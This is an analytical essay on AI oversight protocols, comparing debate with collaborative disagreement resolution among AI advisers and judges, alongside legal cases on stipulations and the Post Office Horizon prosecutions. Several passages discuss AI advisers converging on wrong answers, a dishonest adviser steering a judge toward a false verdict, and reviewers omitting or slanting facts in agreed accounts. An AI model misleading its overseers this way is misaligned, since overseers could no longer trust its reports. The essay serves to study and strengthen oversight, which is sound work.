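A manager might try to avoid one-sided judgments by making an AI judge list the evidence for and against before deciding. Xu (2026) tested this in fact-checking in *Cherry-pick Override*. The judges read a claim and some evidence, then decided whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence contradicted this for healthy people but included a warning about prolonged use of N-95 masks by patients with lung disease. A panel of three models answered "refutes" with 96% average confidence, although the dataset's label was "conflicting".

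Xu then tested four newer models on 150 claims labelled as conflicting in the dataset. Xu instructed the models not to reduce mixed evidence to one side and gave them three examples. The table shows how many times they still reduced it to one side.

| Judge | One-sided verdicts without a list | One-sided verdicts after listing both sides | Of those, cases where the judge had listed opposing evidence |
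|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 44 | 27 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45 | 33 | 23 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72 | 58 | 27 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 32 | 37 | 13 |

Making a list reduced the number of one-sided verdicts for three of the four judges. But in about two-thirds of the first two judges' remaining one-sided verdicts, the judge had listed evidence against its own conclusion, typically two items. In a separate test that didn't require a list first, Xu asked the judges in a new session whether the evidence pointed both ways. GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes for 29 of its 44 one-sided verdicts, and Claude Sonnet 5 for 28 of 45, with quotations from each side.

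Some of these verdicts may not be mistakes. A judge can list two weak objections and reasonably decide that the claim is still supported. Nobody has independently confirmed the dataset's labels for conflicting evidence, and the original annotators agreed only fairly well across the whole dataset. The judges also gave one-sided verdicts at similar rates when evidence was labeled as missing, so they may be reluctant to leave any question open rather than having particular difficulty with opposing arguments.

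The finding is still a warning for both kinds of briefing. Even if an agreed account lists the missing kidney tests, or reviewer B argues the point well, an AI judge could repeat the point accurately and still approve the change. Checking that the judge mentioned a fact doesn't show that the fact affected its decision.

One remedy is to take part of the decision away from the judge. Xu let the three-model panel give a one-sided verdict only if no member had reported a conflict. One-sided verdicts on conflicting claims fell from 18.7% to 10.0%, but the panel's accuracy on claims with one-sided evidence also fell, from 78% to 67%. The hospital could similarly block acceptance until someone has tested every safety fault on the judge's list. That would delay some harmless changes, but the manager would no longer depend on the judge giving the missing kidney tests enough weight.

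## Collaboration against debate in direct tests with AI advisers

If a weak judge can't weigh two opposing arguments, the advisers could try to settle their disagreement before it reaches the judge. In Disagreement Resolution, which Jiang and colleagues compared with debate, the advisers try to do this by looking for the source of the disagreement.

### Settling a disagreement turn by turn

Two AI advisers answer a multiple-choice question separately, each with a few steps of reasoning. If their answers differ, they have up to five turns to resolve the disagreement. On each turn, both advisers do the following:

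1. Read the other's latest answer and reasoning, and list every concrete conflict, such as a different number or an unstated assumption. This is the search for the crux.
2. Record who has the stronger argument on each conflict.
3. Keep their own answer or adopt the other's, and rewrite their reasoning to fit.
4. Rate their confidence as low, medium or high.

The discussion stops as soon as the answers match, and a judge model then gives the verdict. In the debate version, each adviser must defend its original answer for all five turns.

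Jiang and colleagues give the example of a puzzle where the goal is to make 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number exactly once. The solution is (3 + 3/7) × 7, and the models had to choose the correct intermediate result. Claude Sonnet 4 correctly chose 3/7. GPT-4o chose 6, proposing 3 × 7 + 3, which leaves out one of the sevens.

| Turn | GPT-4o's answer | Claude Sonnet 4's answer |
|---|---|---|
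| Start | 6 | 3/7 |
| 1 | 3/7 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 3/7 |
| 3 | 3/7 | 3/7 |

The advisers swapped answers, swapped back, and then agreed on the right one. Claude pointed out the missing seven only on the third turn, when GPT-4o was already changing its answer, so that can't be what persuaded GPT-4o. The result also depended on luck, because if GPT-4o had stuck to 6 on the first turn, the discussion would have ended with both advisers wrong. When the same models debated the puzzle, Claude pointed out the missing seven to the judge, and the judge also chose the right answer.

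### Three endings and a formula

A discussion can end in a shared truth, where both advisers hold the right answer; in an agreement trap, where both hold the same wrong one; or in lasting disagreement. The judge's accuracy is then approximately

(1 − ε_agr) × P_truth + (1 − ε_dis) × q × P_dis

P_truth is the probability of a shared truth, and P_dis is the probability of lasting disagreement. The judge rejects an agreed answer with probability ε_agr. When the advisers still disagree, it rejects both answers with probability ε_dis, and its average chance of picking the right one of the two is q. The agreement trap adds nothing to the score, because a judge that nearly always accepts agreed answers will accept the wrong ones too.

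Suppose that on 100 disputed questions the advisers agree on the right answer 62 times, agree on a wrong one 36 times and fail to agree twice. A judge that accepts every agreed answer and tosses a coin for the other two will get 63 right on average. A judge that accepts the agreed answers and settles the other two correctly will get 64. In a debate all 100 questions stay in dispute, so the coin-tosser gets 50 on average and the perfect judge gets 100. Collaboration therefore helps a poor judge but leaves a good judge with few disputes to settle.

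### What the judges scored

Jiang and colleagues used 620 very hard exam questions from three question sets. They kept only questions on which the advisers disagreed of their own accord and exactly one was right. They used two pairs of advisers and two weak judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the judges and question sets.

| What the judge received | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Overall |
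|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Independent arguments from both advisers | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Disagreement Resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| *For comparison: the stronger adviser alone* | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

Collaboration beat debate in ten of the twelve combinations of advisers, judge and question set, and eight of those differences were statistically significant. However, debate was a weak baseline, because judges who read debates did no better on average than the 50% they would have scored by choosing between the two advisers' answers at random. Judges did better when they read the advisers' arguments without any replies.

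A manager who always accepted the stronger adviser's first answer would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than a judge with two advisers and up to five turns of discussion. But the manager would first need to know which adviser was stronger.

A further test was more favourable to collaboration. Jiang and colleagues removed questions until each adviser in a pair was right about half the time, so following either one would give a score of about 50%. Across the twelve combinations, collaboration averaged 59% and debate 42%. This is the study's best evidence that the discussion itself can lead to the right answer, and that the weaker adviser doesn't simply defer to the stronger one. But collaboration did badly on questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, the hardest set, where judges working with GPT-4o and Claude scored only 34–36%, well below what either adviser would have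 scored alone.

Independent arguments beat collaboration for that pair in the main results because of the same set, on which judges scored about 57% with independent arguments and 38% after collaboration. The advisers must often have talked each other into the wrong answer. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a long exchange may be harder to follow, but that is unlikely to be the main reason, because a judge that accepts whatever the advisers agree on doesn't need to follow it.

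How readily they changed their minds supports this. The published frequencies of each type of move give the following rates per turn.

| Adviser | Gave up a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% |

GPT-4o changed its answer on most turns, almost regardless of whether the answer was right. Claude changed its answer less often but was hardly more selective. Kimi was much more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a right one, and only its pair gained from collaborating. A manager who tests two reviewers on old cases could also count how often each gives up a right answer.

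Stated confidence would not have helped the judge tell when the advisers were wrong. To measure calibration (how well confidence matches results), Jiang and colleagues counted "high" as 75% and squared the gap between confidence and outcome. They found squared gaps of 0.07 to 0.14 when advisers were right and 0.41 to 0.55 when they were wrong, and concluded that advisers were well calibrated when they kept or moved to the correct answer. But an adviser that always answered "high" would score 0.06 when right and 0.56 when wrong, so the results look much like those of advisers that reported high confidence most of the time, whether right or wrong.

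This also weakens the same paper's theoretical result that collaboration beats debate when the judge is weak enough and the advisers are reasonably calibrated. The proof guarantees a shared truth with probability at least 1 − 8β, where β is the average squared gap of the worse-calibrated adviser. If β is above one-eighth, this bound is negative and guarantees nothing.

### What is left for the judge to do?

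As the judge, GPT-4o-mini accepted the advisers' answer in 605 of the 607 cases where they agreed. They failed to agree in only 12 others. GPT-4o-mini's published scores imply that at least 215 of the 605 answers it accepted were wrong. A fixed rule that accepted every agreed answer and tossed a coin when there was none would have scored within about two percentage points of GPT-4o-mini.

The instructions allowed the judge to overrule an agreement but required it to rely on logical coherence and consistency, not on its knowledge of the subject. Two advisers who have spent several turns adjusting to each other can easily give coherent reasons for the same mistake. A hospital manager who checked only whether the reviewers' page made sense could miss a shared mistake in the same way.

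The judge could add more by requiring an answer in a form that is easy to check. If the advisers had to list the numbers in their proposed solution, even a judge who is bad at puzzles could reject 3 × 7 + 3 by counting the sevens.

More capable judges seem to benefit more from debate. With GPT-4o and Claude as advisers, collaboration was 6.3 points better than debate for the weakest judges but 3.7 and 2.8 points worse for the two stronger groups. These differences are small and come from one pair of advisers, and even the strongest judge, GPT-4, is very weak by current standards. Still, the results fit the formula, in which a better judge improves a debate but can hardly improve an agreed answer. A hospital that replaced its judge with a better model might therefore have reason to change the procedure too.

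Jiang and colleagues, who assume reliable advisers, state that a fundamentally dishonest one would be about as dangerous in either procedure, but they didn't test this, and it seems doubtful. An honest adviser has to keep objecting in front of the judge in a debate but can give way in a collaboration, and the judge may then accept the agreed answer without weighing the objection. They did instruct advisers to seek or resist agreement, and on 126 questions this changed the number of correct verdicts by at most one. That is reassuring about mild flattery, but it doesn't show what would happen if an adviser tried to get a false answer accepted.

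### Agreement traps in other experiments

Several experiments without a judge also suggest that models can agree for poor reasons. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) studied groups of three models that began split two to one and ended unanimous. In 73–83% of cases, depending on the model, the group settled on the original majority's answer, so a mistake shared by two models could easily have become the group's answer.

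Friendlier advisers may make the problem worse. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) varied how prompts described the relations between models. On questions with right answers, the final majority vote was less accurate with wholly positive relations than with no stated relations in ten of twelve comparisons. Teams could agree more often but be right less often when they did. It isn't clear how this happened, because the changes in how often groups overturned a right or a wrong majority could have been due to chance.

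A model may be more accurate when it reviews its own work than when it discusses that work with other models. In one comparison in *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), accuracy was 65.3% with self-review and 62.0% with peer discussion. On a set of hard arithmetic problems, one model abandoned a correct answer 70% of the time after seeing other models' reasoning.

Stopping as soon as everyone agrees, as Disagreement Resolution does, is therefore risky. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) found that when groups stopped early because they agreed, their accuracy ranged from 67.9% to 94.9%. The manager would have to know where in that range the reviewers fall, which depends on both the kind of question and the models.

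### Criticism without a contest

Advisers can also help each other find mistakes without having to agree. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) compared a procedure of this kind, ColMAD (collaborative multi-agent debate), with a competitive debate and a consensus-seeking discussion. A version of the paper appeared at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference.

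They object that competition can turn into cheap talk. Suppose reviewer A always calls a new program safe and reviewer B always calls it unsafe, whatever the code does. The manager learns nothing from either and ignores both, so neither reviewer gains by becoming more informative, and the situation can continue indefinitely. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium. Because it is always possible, competition alone can't guarantee that the manager will do better than with the reviewers' initial answers.

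This is a worst case, and Chen and colleagues accept that other researchers have found debate informative in some settings. The argument also assumes that claims are cheap talk, meaning they are free to make and impossible to check. It therefore doesn't apply if B can produce a patient record on which the program gives a wrong dose.

Consensus-seeking has a different fault, which is that it can discard information the judge needs. Let M be everything the advisers tell each other, and let Φ(M) be the part both accept. Φ(M) can't contain more information than M, so an ideal judge makes at least as many mistakes with Φ(M) as with M, and makes more if a discarded disagreement would sometimes have changed the verdict. This applies to an agreed account that omits the reviewers' disagreements. But the proof assumes a judge who can read everything and weigh it perfectly. A manager with only an hour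 may still decide better from the agreed account.

Chen and colleagues also prove that collaboration is at least as good as consensus-seeking, which is at least as good as competition. Much of this ranking follows from their definitions. They judge competition by its worst stable outcome and the other two by their best, and they define collaborative advisers as wanting to inform the judge. The proof therefore shows what truthful advisers could achieve, but not that asking advisers to collaborate makes them truthful.

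ColMAD advisers still defend opposite answers. Each has to name two to four checks that could decide the question, apply them to both sides, state the opponent's strongest correct point, and admit one way its own argument could fail. In the dosing case, B would still argue for refusal but would have to concede that 1,990 of 2,000 doses matched. A would have to say what happens to a patient without a recent kidney test. If the advisers' initial answers match, though, ColMAD accepts the shared answer without discussion, even if it is wrong.

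### Finding errors in GPT-4's work

Chen and colleagues tested the procedures on GPT-4 responses that might contain an error, such as a maths problem that broke the instructions for writing it. They scored the procedures with F2, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of flagged responses that contained an error, with more weight on the former. The table shows average scores over ten runs, on a scale from 0 to 100. The model named first also acted as the judge.

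| Advisers | Better adviser alone | Competitive | Consensus-seeking | ColMAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini and Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

ColMAD beat competition by a wide margin and consensus-seeking by a small but statistically significant one. But GPT-4o-mini would have done better alone than it did with the much weaker Mistral Small.

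The scores also favor any procedure that flags many responses. About 62% of the responses contained an error, so a checker that flagged every response without reading it would score about 89, higher than anything in the table. The published scores from a separate single run are detailed enough to work out the actual verdicts on two of the three tasks. They cover 280 responses, 174 of them with errors, with GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B as advisers and GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

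| Procedure | Errors caught (of 174) | False alarms (of 106 sound responses) | Correct verdicts (of 280) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 174 | 106 | 174 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 153 | 83 | 176 |
| Competitive | 88 | 40 | 154 |
| Consensus-seeking | 160 | 87 | 179 |
| ColMAD | 165 | 90 | 181 |

Competition missed about half of the errors but raised far fewer false alarms than ColMAD. ColMAD was right only seven more times than a checker that flagged everything. If a missed error means an overdose, the manager may well prefer ColMAD. But it flagged 85% of the sound responses, and staff would probably soon ignore it.

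The prompts differ in more than their tone, which makes it hard to tell how much collaboration itself contributed. ColMAD advisers were also told to support claims with quotations that software could match to the source, to state their confidence, and to audit their own arguments. With Llama as the judge, ColMAD scored 86.2 in the single run, and 85.6 without these three additions. The main results for the same models give 85.5 for consensus-seeking and 80.2 for competition. Without the additions, ColMAD was therefore still well ahead of competition but level with consensus-seeking. (In discussing this test, Chen and colleagues quote much lower scores for the two rivals, 75.4 and 57.3, which don't match their main results for this pair.)

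The competitive advisers also argued about every response, even when their initial answers matched. Limiting the argument to disputed responses raised the competitive score, but it stayed below ColMAD's for every pair.

In the main experiments, the judge was the same model as one of the advisers, so it wasn't a weak judge. Chen and colleagues also tested a weaker judge, Mistral-7B, with two copies of GPT-4o-mini as advisers. It scored 74 with ColMAD's supportive criticism and 53 with competitive debate, but it would have done better by accepting the answer GPT-4o-mini gave on its own, which scored 82. Using two copies of one model doesn't explain most of the 8-point gap between ColMAD and GPT-4o-mini alone, because ColMAD scored 81 when GPT-4o-mini judged the same pair.

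### Agreeing on an answer or on the facts

Neither study asked advisers to write a neutral account of the facts. Two reviewers using Disagreement Resolution could agree that the manager should accept the dosing program without mentioning that the trial run included no records without a recent kidney test. Under ColMAD they might mention it, but as part of an argument for one side.

The difference matters because advisers can agree on that fact and still disagree about acceptance. The manager would then have a decision to make and something to base it on, whereas GPT-4o-mini was left to approve a verdict the advisers had already reached. An agreed page of facts might therefore avoid some agreement traps, but it could create others if the reviewers choose the facts to suit a conclusion they share.

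In a direct test, the same two advisers would write a page that both accept, with no recommendation. One group of judges would decide from the page, another from a debate, and a third from the page followed by a debate about whatever it left open. The advisers would also need something to gain from the verdict. In Jiang and colleagues' study, which used exam questions, both advisers had the same text and neither had a reason to prefer a wrong answer, while a company's reviewer may know about a failed trial that nobody else has seen.

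## What an agreed account can leave out

A company's reviewer who knows about a failed trial can sign a page of true statements that doesn't mention it. So can a reviewer who has never heard of the trial. Suppose reviewers A and B settle four facts about the dosing program:

- The hospital ran both versions on the records of 2,000 past patients.
- The two doses were within 5% of each other for 1,990 of them.
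- In all 2,000 cases, the new version produced a dose without interrupting staff.
- The new version bases every dose on the latest kidney result on file.

All four are correct, and a manager who read them would probably conclude that the hospital had tried the program on every kind of patient. But all 2,000 patients had a recent kidney test, and the page doesn't mention patients without one, the only group that the new version treats differently.

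An opponent who wanted the manager to refuse the change might find the gap by comparing the trial's records with those of the hospital's patients. Of the hospital's last 5,000 patients, 40 had no kidney test from the past six months. At that rate, 2,000 patients picked at random would include about 16 of them, and the chance of picking none is about one in ten million. Somebody must have selected the records, perhaps by dropping every incomplete file. B could then tell the manager that the trial left out these patients and that the new version sets their doses using an old test result. Asking whether trial records are typical exposes the fault here, though it can also be a delaying tactic.

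The reviewers might have left this gap for several reasons.

| Reason for the gap | In the dosing case | Would an opponent fill it? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither reviewer knows | Neither asked how the hospital chose the 2,000 records | Perhaps, because B would be looking for reasons to refuse |
| One reviewer knows and keeps quiet | A has seen the filter that removed incomplete files | Only if B can see the same files or has a clue |
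| Both prefer silence | Mentioning the gap would mean a new trial, which neither wants to run | No, so someone else would have to |
| Compromise wording blurs it | A wants "handles missing tests", B wants "untested without a recent test", and they settle on "uses available results" | Yes, because B could keep its own sentence |

The manager usually can't tell from the page which of these happened, yet the remedies differ. Requiring A to hand over its files doesn't help if A doesn't know about the gap either.

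### Holding people to what they signed

In 2004 the Hastings College of the Law, a public law school in California, refused to recognise a student chapter of the Christian Legal Society because it excluded students on grounds of religion and sexual orientation. The Society sued. In December 2005 the two sides stipulated that Hastings required recognised groups to accept any student, regardless of status or beliefs, so that the Democratic Caucus, for example, could not bar Republicans.

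The opinions in Justia's *Christian Legal Soc. v. Martinez* (2010) show how much depended on that stipulation. The Society wanted the US Supreme Court to instead judge the school's written policy, which banned discrimination on listed grounds such as religion. The Society argued that this policy let a political club insist on shared beliefs but not a religious club. According to the oral argument transcript in *Christian Legal Society Chapter v. Martinez*, one justice had to ask the lawyers which case was before the Court.

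Five justices held the Society to the stipulation. Ruth Bader Ginsburg's majority opinion quoted a legal encyclopedia's rule that parties may not later suggest "that any material fact was omitted". The majority then considered only the accept-everyone rule and upheld it.

Samuel Alito, writing for the other four, agreed that the stipulation bound both sides but pointed out how little it covered. The parties had agreed that the rule existed in December 2005, but not that it existed some fifteen months earlier, when Hastings turned the Society down. Alito found no evidence of the rule before the dean described it in testimony in July 2005. Two months before that, Hastings had admitted in a court filing that political and cultural groups could choose members committed to their ideals. The Democratic Caucus's bylaws let it exclude students who consistently disregarded its aims.

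The majority replied that the Society sought only a change in its future treatment, so the current rule was what mattered, and that testimony from school officials supported the stipulation. It did not decide whether Hastings enforced the rule selectively, and a lower court could still consider that argument if the Society had preserved it.

The majority's approach makes sense in a lawsuit, because nobody could rely on a stipulation if the other side could escape it later. A party that signs a badly drafted stipulation bears most of the loss, but in the dosing case a patient would bear it. The manager should therefore let either reviewer reopen the page at any time to add a missing fact, even if this causes some delay.

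The manager should also be wary of the present tense. "The hospital requires a kidney test before the first dose" could be true even if the hospital introduced the rule last week and half the wards ignore it.

Courts can sometimes refuse a stipulation that is plainly wrong, as the US Supreme Court did in *Swift v. Hocking Valley* (1917). Swift & Company, a meat packer, refused to pay a railway's charge of $1 a day for each loaded car left standing for more than two days. Swift owned the cars and argued that they were on its own private track. For the appeal, lawyers for both sides stipulated that the track was Swift's. But the case file included Swift's agreement to use the land, under which the railway owned and controlled the track. The Court gave the stipulation no effect, and Swift lost.

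The ruling is narrow and doesn't let judges reject an agreed fact just because they doubt it. The stipulation was made only for the appeal, and who controlled the track depended on the legal effect of a written contract, which is for a court to decide. The justices also needed the contract so that they could compare the stipulation with it. Even the full case file might not have helped if the lawyers had merely left something out. A manager with the trial records could check all four facts about the dosing program, find them correct and still not notice what was missing.

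### What a bare fact fails to convey

An agreed sentence can state the right fact and still tell the judge too little. In *Old Chief v. United States* (1997), the US Supreme Court explained why, and also why a short admission is sometimes better than the evidence behind it.

After a 1993 fight in which someone fired a gun, prosecutors charged Johnny Lynn Old Chief with assault and with possessing a firearm despite an earlier conviction for a serious crime. He offered to admit the conviction so that the jury wouldn't hear what it was for. The earlier crime was an assault causing serious injury, and jurors might have reasoned that a man who had attacked one person had probably attacked another. The prosecutor refused, the trial judge let the jury see the record, and the jury convicted him on every charge.

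The Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that the trial judge should have accepted the admission. But most of its reasoning about evidence supports prosecutors who want to show what happened. "A syllogism is not a story", David Souter wrote for the majority. An account of a shooting can establish who fired, what harm the shooting did and why the person fired, while an admission covers a single point. Jurors also expect to see a gun if the charge involves one, and they may hold its absence against the prosecution. If a trial suddenly switches from witnesses to a one-line admission, they may wonder what the lawyers are keeping from them.

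An earlier conviction is different because it is a legal status that another court settled before the events on trial. The firearms law applied to nearly any felony, from an offence involving undersized lobsters to murder, so the jury did not need to know the name of the crime. Under Souter's method, a judge should compare each piece of evidence with the available substitutes and give it less weight if a substitute proves about as much with less risk of misleading the jury.

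The hospital manager could use the same method. The reviewers can agree that the supplier holds the right licence. For the missing kidney tests, a printout would be better than an agreed sentence. It might show an 82-year-old patient whose last test was fourteen months ago, with a full dose and no warning on the screen. The manager would learn from it how old a result can be and what staff would see. But if B attached the story of a patient who died because of a different program from the same supplier, that death might lead the manager to refuse this change, so an agreed line recording the earlier incident would be safer.

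Souter worried about jurors who notice a gap and become suspicious. A smoothly written agreed page may be more dangerous because the manager has no reason to suspect anything is missing.

Short statements are also hard to draft. Old Chief's lawyers proposed wording for the jury that the Court found ambiguous. Jurors could not have told whether he was admitting that his conviction met the legal definition, which excludes some business offences and minor state crimes, or only that his crime was punishable by more than a year in prison.

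### Guilty pleas that could not blame the software

Wrongful prosecutions in Britain show what can happen when one side controls both the records and the wording. Subpostmasters, who run local post offices, did their accounts on Horizon, a Fujitsu computer system. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office assumed that the money was missing, and it prosecuted many subpostmasters itself. In *Hamilton & Others v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal found that these cases contained no evidence of a shortfall except Horizon's own data. It also accepted an earlier finding that faults in Horizon had caused false shortfalls many times.

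Some subpostmasters pleaded guilty on a written basis of plea, which sets out the version of events that the defendant accepts. It resembles an agreed account when the prosecution accepts it too. Hughie Thomas had told investigators that Horizon's mistakes caused his losses, and had called its helpdesk 13 times. A Post Office lawyer later noted instructions to accept a guilty plea to false accounting provided "the Defendant accepts that the Horizon system was working perfectly". Four days after that note, in September 2006, Thomas pleaded guilty to false accounting on the basis that Horizon was not to blame and that he didn't know how the shortage had arisen. The judge sentenced him to nine months in prison.

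Josephine Hamilton's case was similar. The Post Office's own investigator had reported no evidence of theft, but the Post Office kept open the threat of a theft charge and refused any plea that blamed the computer. The Court of Appeal quashed both convictions, along with many others.

These pleas don't fit any of the reasons in the table. Thomas suspected the fault and had complained about it, but signed anyway because the alternative looked worse. A signature is weak evidence that an account is complete if the person signing had something to lose by refusing.

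Julian Wilson managed to keep some of his complaint in his agreed basis of plea, which attributed the losses to "staff or systemic errors". The phrase could mean a careless clerk or a faulty computer system, and the Post Office never investigated which it was. His widow won his appeal after he died.

Each successful prosecution also made the next one easier. The Court of Appeal noted that the Post Office cited the lack of any successful challenge to Horizon as a reason to trust it. Similarly, if the hospital kept a file of agreed pages that never mentioned a problem with kidney tests, a later reviewer could cite the file as evidence that the tests had no problem.

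A change of wording in Thomas's case may have mattered too. Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer, drafted a statement about transactions that had recorded a value of zero, and gave "system failure" as one possible cause. In closing submissions to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024), Jenkins's lawyers quoted a Post Office investigator's objection that this was a poor choice of words because it might support Thomas's claim. They said the investigator deleted the phrase, though the investigator told the Inquiry he wouldn't have done so. They also said Jenkins meant failures on the banking side, not in Horizon. If so, a precise explanation would have served everyone better than the original phrase or its deletion.

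Giannouris and colleagues found that AI models writing summaries slanted the wording much more than the choice of facts. Liu and colleagues showed that rhetoric can sway people even when every fact is true. Two models negotiating a page might therefore mention the missing kidney tests, but in a mild sentence near the bottom. Neither experiment required a second adviser to approve the text, so it isn't clear how much of the slant an opponent would remove.

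### One named fault and 200,000 log entries

Seema Misra pleaded not guilty to theft, so her trial in October 2010 had an opposing side with strong reason to investigate, which an agreed account lacks. The defence instructed its own computer expert, Professor Charles McLachlan, but he couldn't get the most important records.

McLachlan's table of possible faults shows how narrow the discussion became. Jenkins, who gave evidence for the prosecution, confirmed that pressing the Fast Cash button could make Horizon treat a rejected card payment as cash. McLachlan wanted to know whether Fujitsu's testing had found similar problems, but he had no test results to look at. He estimated that he would need two weeks once he received the full information. Jenkins replied that he had checked all the rejected card payments and that they didn't explain the shortfall, which dealt with the known problem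 but didn't answer McLachlan's question about others.

The prosecution did disclose a fault that had affected a branch in Callendar Square, Falkirk. Its barrister, Warwick Tatford, says in his written statement to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2023) that he also asked for any other faults to be disclosed. The closing submissions for Jenkins describe how this request got lost. Early in 2010 the Post Office wanted a statement about "known problems in the Horizon system that Fujitsu are aware of". By March it was asking Jenkins to examine the data from Misra's branch. In his statement that month, he mentioned "occasional failures", named only Callendar Square, and said he knew of no such faults reported by Misra's branch.

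Counsel to the Inquiry suggested to Jenkins that a reader would think Fujitsu knew of no other faults. His lawyers answer that he wrote "failures" in the plural and that nobody had told him what an expert witness must disclose. Both sides could be right, because a page can mislead its reader even if its author answered the last question they were asked as accurately as they could.

In July 2010 the two experts met, as the judge had directed. The defence then asked for Fujitsu's known error log and the records of changes to the system. Jenkins told the Post Office that Fujitsu recorded faults from testing and live use together, and that there were around 200,000. He doubted that looking through them would help McLachlan much. The Post Office refused the request on Tatford's advice. The defence did receive over 400,000 lines of transactions from Misra's branch. In October the jury convicted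 Misra of stealing £74,609.84.

The experts' meeting was intended from the start to help the Post Office's case, not as a joint search for the facts. In an email that March, Jarnail Singh (2010), a Post Office lawyer, told Jenkins to meet McLachlan and discuss his concerns so that he could "rebut" them. The Independent, which describes Misra's conviction as wrongful, reports that Singh also asked for the "shortest span" of logs that would disprove McLachlan's conclusions. According to the legal news site RollOnFriday, Jenkins wrote in his draft that McLachlan's theories lacked "a thorough justification", and Tatford suggested saying instead that they had no evidential basis at all.

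Suppose the two experts had instead signed a page stating that Fast Cash could misrecord a payment, that this didn't explain the shortfall and that a fault had once occurred in Falkirk. The jurors would have had a calmer briefing but still wouldn't have known about the log. Tatford later told the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2023) that the disclosure exercise had failed, and that he couldn't see how McLachlan could have worked without considerable help from Fujitsu. An opposing expert who depends on the other side for information may be little better at finding omissions than one who helps write an agreed account.

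### The joint statements of 2019

In *Bates v Post Office*, a civil claim by subpostmasters that the High Court tried in 2019, the two sides' experts produced four joint statements. The second included a table of 29 possible bugs. A barrister in the case called the table particularly helpful because it set out what each expert said about every bug (Opus 2, *Horizons Issues*, trial transcript, 2019). Without it, the barrister said, the lawyers would have had to dig through "interminable reports".

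| | Misra's trial, 2010 | *Bates v Post Office*, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert challenging Horizon | Charles McLachlan | Jason Coyne |
| Main records available | Transactions and event logs from one branch | Included Fujitsu's records of known errors |
| Faults set out | Callendar Square, in Jenkins's statement | 29 possible bugs, in a joint table |
| Outcome | Conviction | Judgment that Horizon had been unreliable |

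The experts did not agree that all 29 entries were faults. According to Henderson Chambers' *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* (2020), some of their answers matched before the trial, but they still disagreed on the central question. The contents list of the judgment, which the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2026) published, shows 52 paragraphs on the experts' agreements and another 139 on the rest of their evidence. The judge found that Horizon was "not remotely robust" between 2000 and 2010. He attached his own list of faults, the High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019), with the years in which each occurred.

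The joint statements also recorded what was missing. The *Third Joint Statement of Jason Coyne and Dr Robert Worden* (2019) left four issues for a later statement because new evidence from the Post Office had arrived too late. A reader could at least see that those issues were still open.

The joint statements deserve only part of the credit. The claimants also had years of accumulated complaints behind them, and they sued as a group, while Misra stood trial alone. But access to the error records probably made the biggest difference. The opening submissions, also published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, have a section on Coyne's review of the kind of records that the defence had failed to get in 2010. McLachlan and Jenkins could not have listed 29 bugs in a joint statement if only one of them could see the records.

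### Rules for drafting

Advocates also leave things out, usually on purpose. B has no reason to tell the manager that 1,990 of the 2,000 doses matched. Adversarial argument handles omissions better than an agreed account only when the other side can find the missing fact. When the other side can't, adversarial argument can fail badly, as it did in Misra's trial. So the risk of omission is a reason to protect an agreed account, but not necessarily to abandon it.

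One protection is a duty to disclose, which would require each reviewer to give the other every test result and known fault, including the unhelpful ones. But reviewers may not comply unless the duty is enforced. The Post Office had such a duty as a prosecutor, and the Court of Appeal found that it deliberately chose not to comply. Duncan Atkinson, a barrister who examined the prosecutions, said in the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Transcript (19/12/2023)* (2023) that he had seen no case in which the Post Office told a defendant about similar complaints in other cases. The hospital has an advantage because it can run AI reviewers on a system that automatically records every file they open and every test they run. B can then read A's record without relying on A's honesty, although the record won't show tests that A avoided running.

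Separate drafts help when one reviewer notices something that the other misses. Suppose each reviewer has a 60% chance of mentioning the missing kidney tests, independent of the other. If the final page includes only points that appear in both drafts, the chance that it mentions the tests falls to 36%. If it includes every point from either draft, the chance rises to 84%. The page will be longer, and the gain shrinks if the reviewers tend to overlook the same things. The manager should also keep both drafts and all the edits, since the deletion of "system failure" was discovered only through the tracked changes.

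A reviewer should be able to add a dissent note without the other's approval. A one-sentence note might have helped the Christian Legal Society: "The parties do not agree on when Hastings adopted this rule or whether it enforces it." The hospital could limit each reviewer to three notes, in order of importance, so that the manager isn't overwhelmed with trivial ones. The page should also list what nobody has tested and how long each test would take, much as McLachlan did. It should begin with the manager's original question, word for word, so that the reviewers can't answer a narrower one unnoticed.

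Signatures need checking as well. In *Jones v Kaney* (2010), an expert signed a joint report and later admitted that she had not approved its contents. Her client lost his case and sued her. The manager could ask each reviewer separately, in a new session, whether it stands by every sentence. Reviewers should also be free to change their minds after signing. Deka Chambers describes a 2015 case in which the judge accepted that an expert may do this but required a clear explanation.

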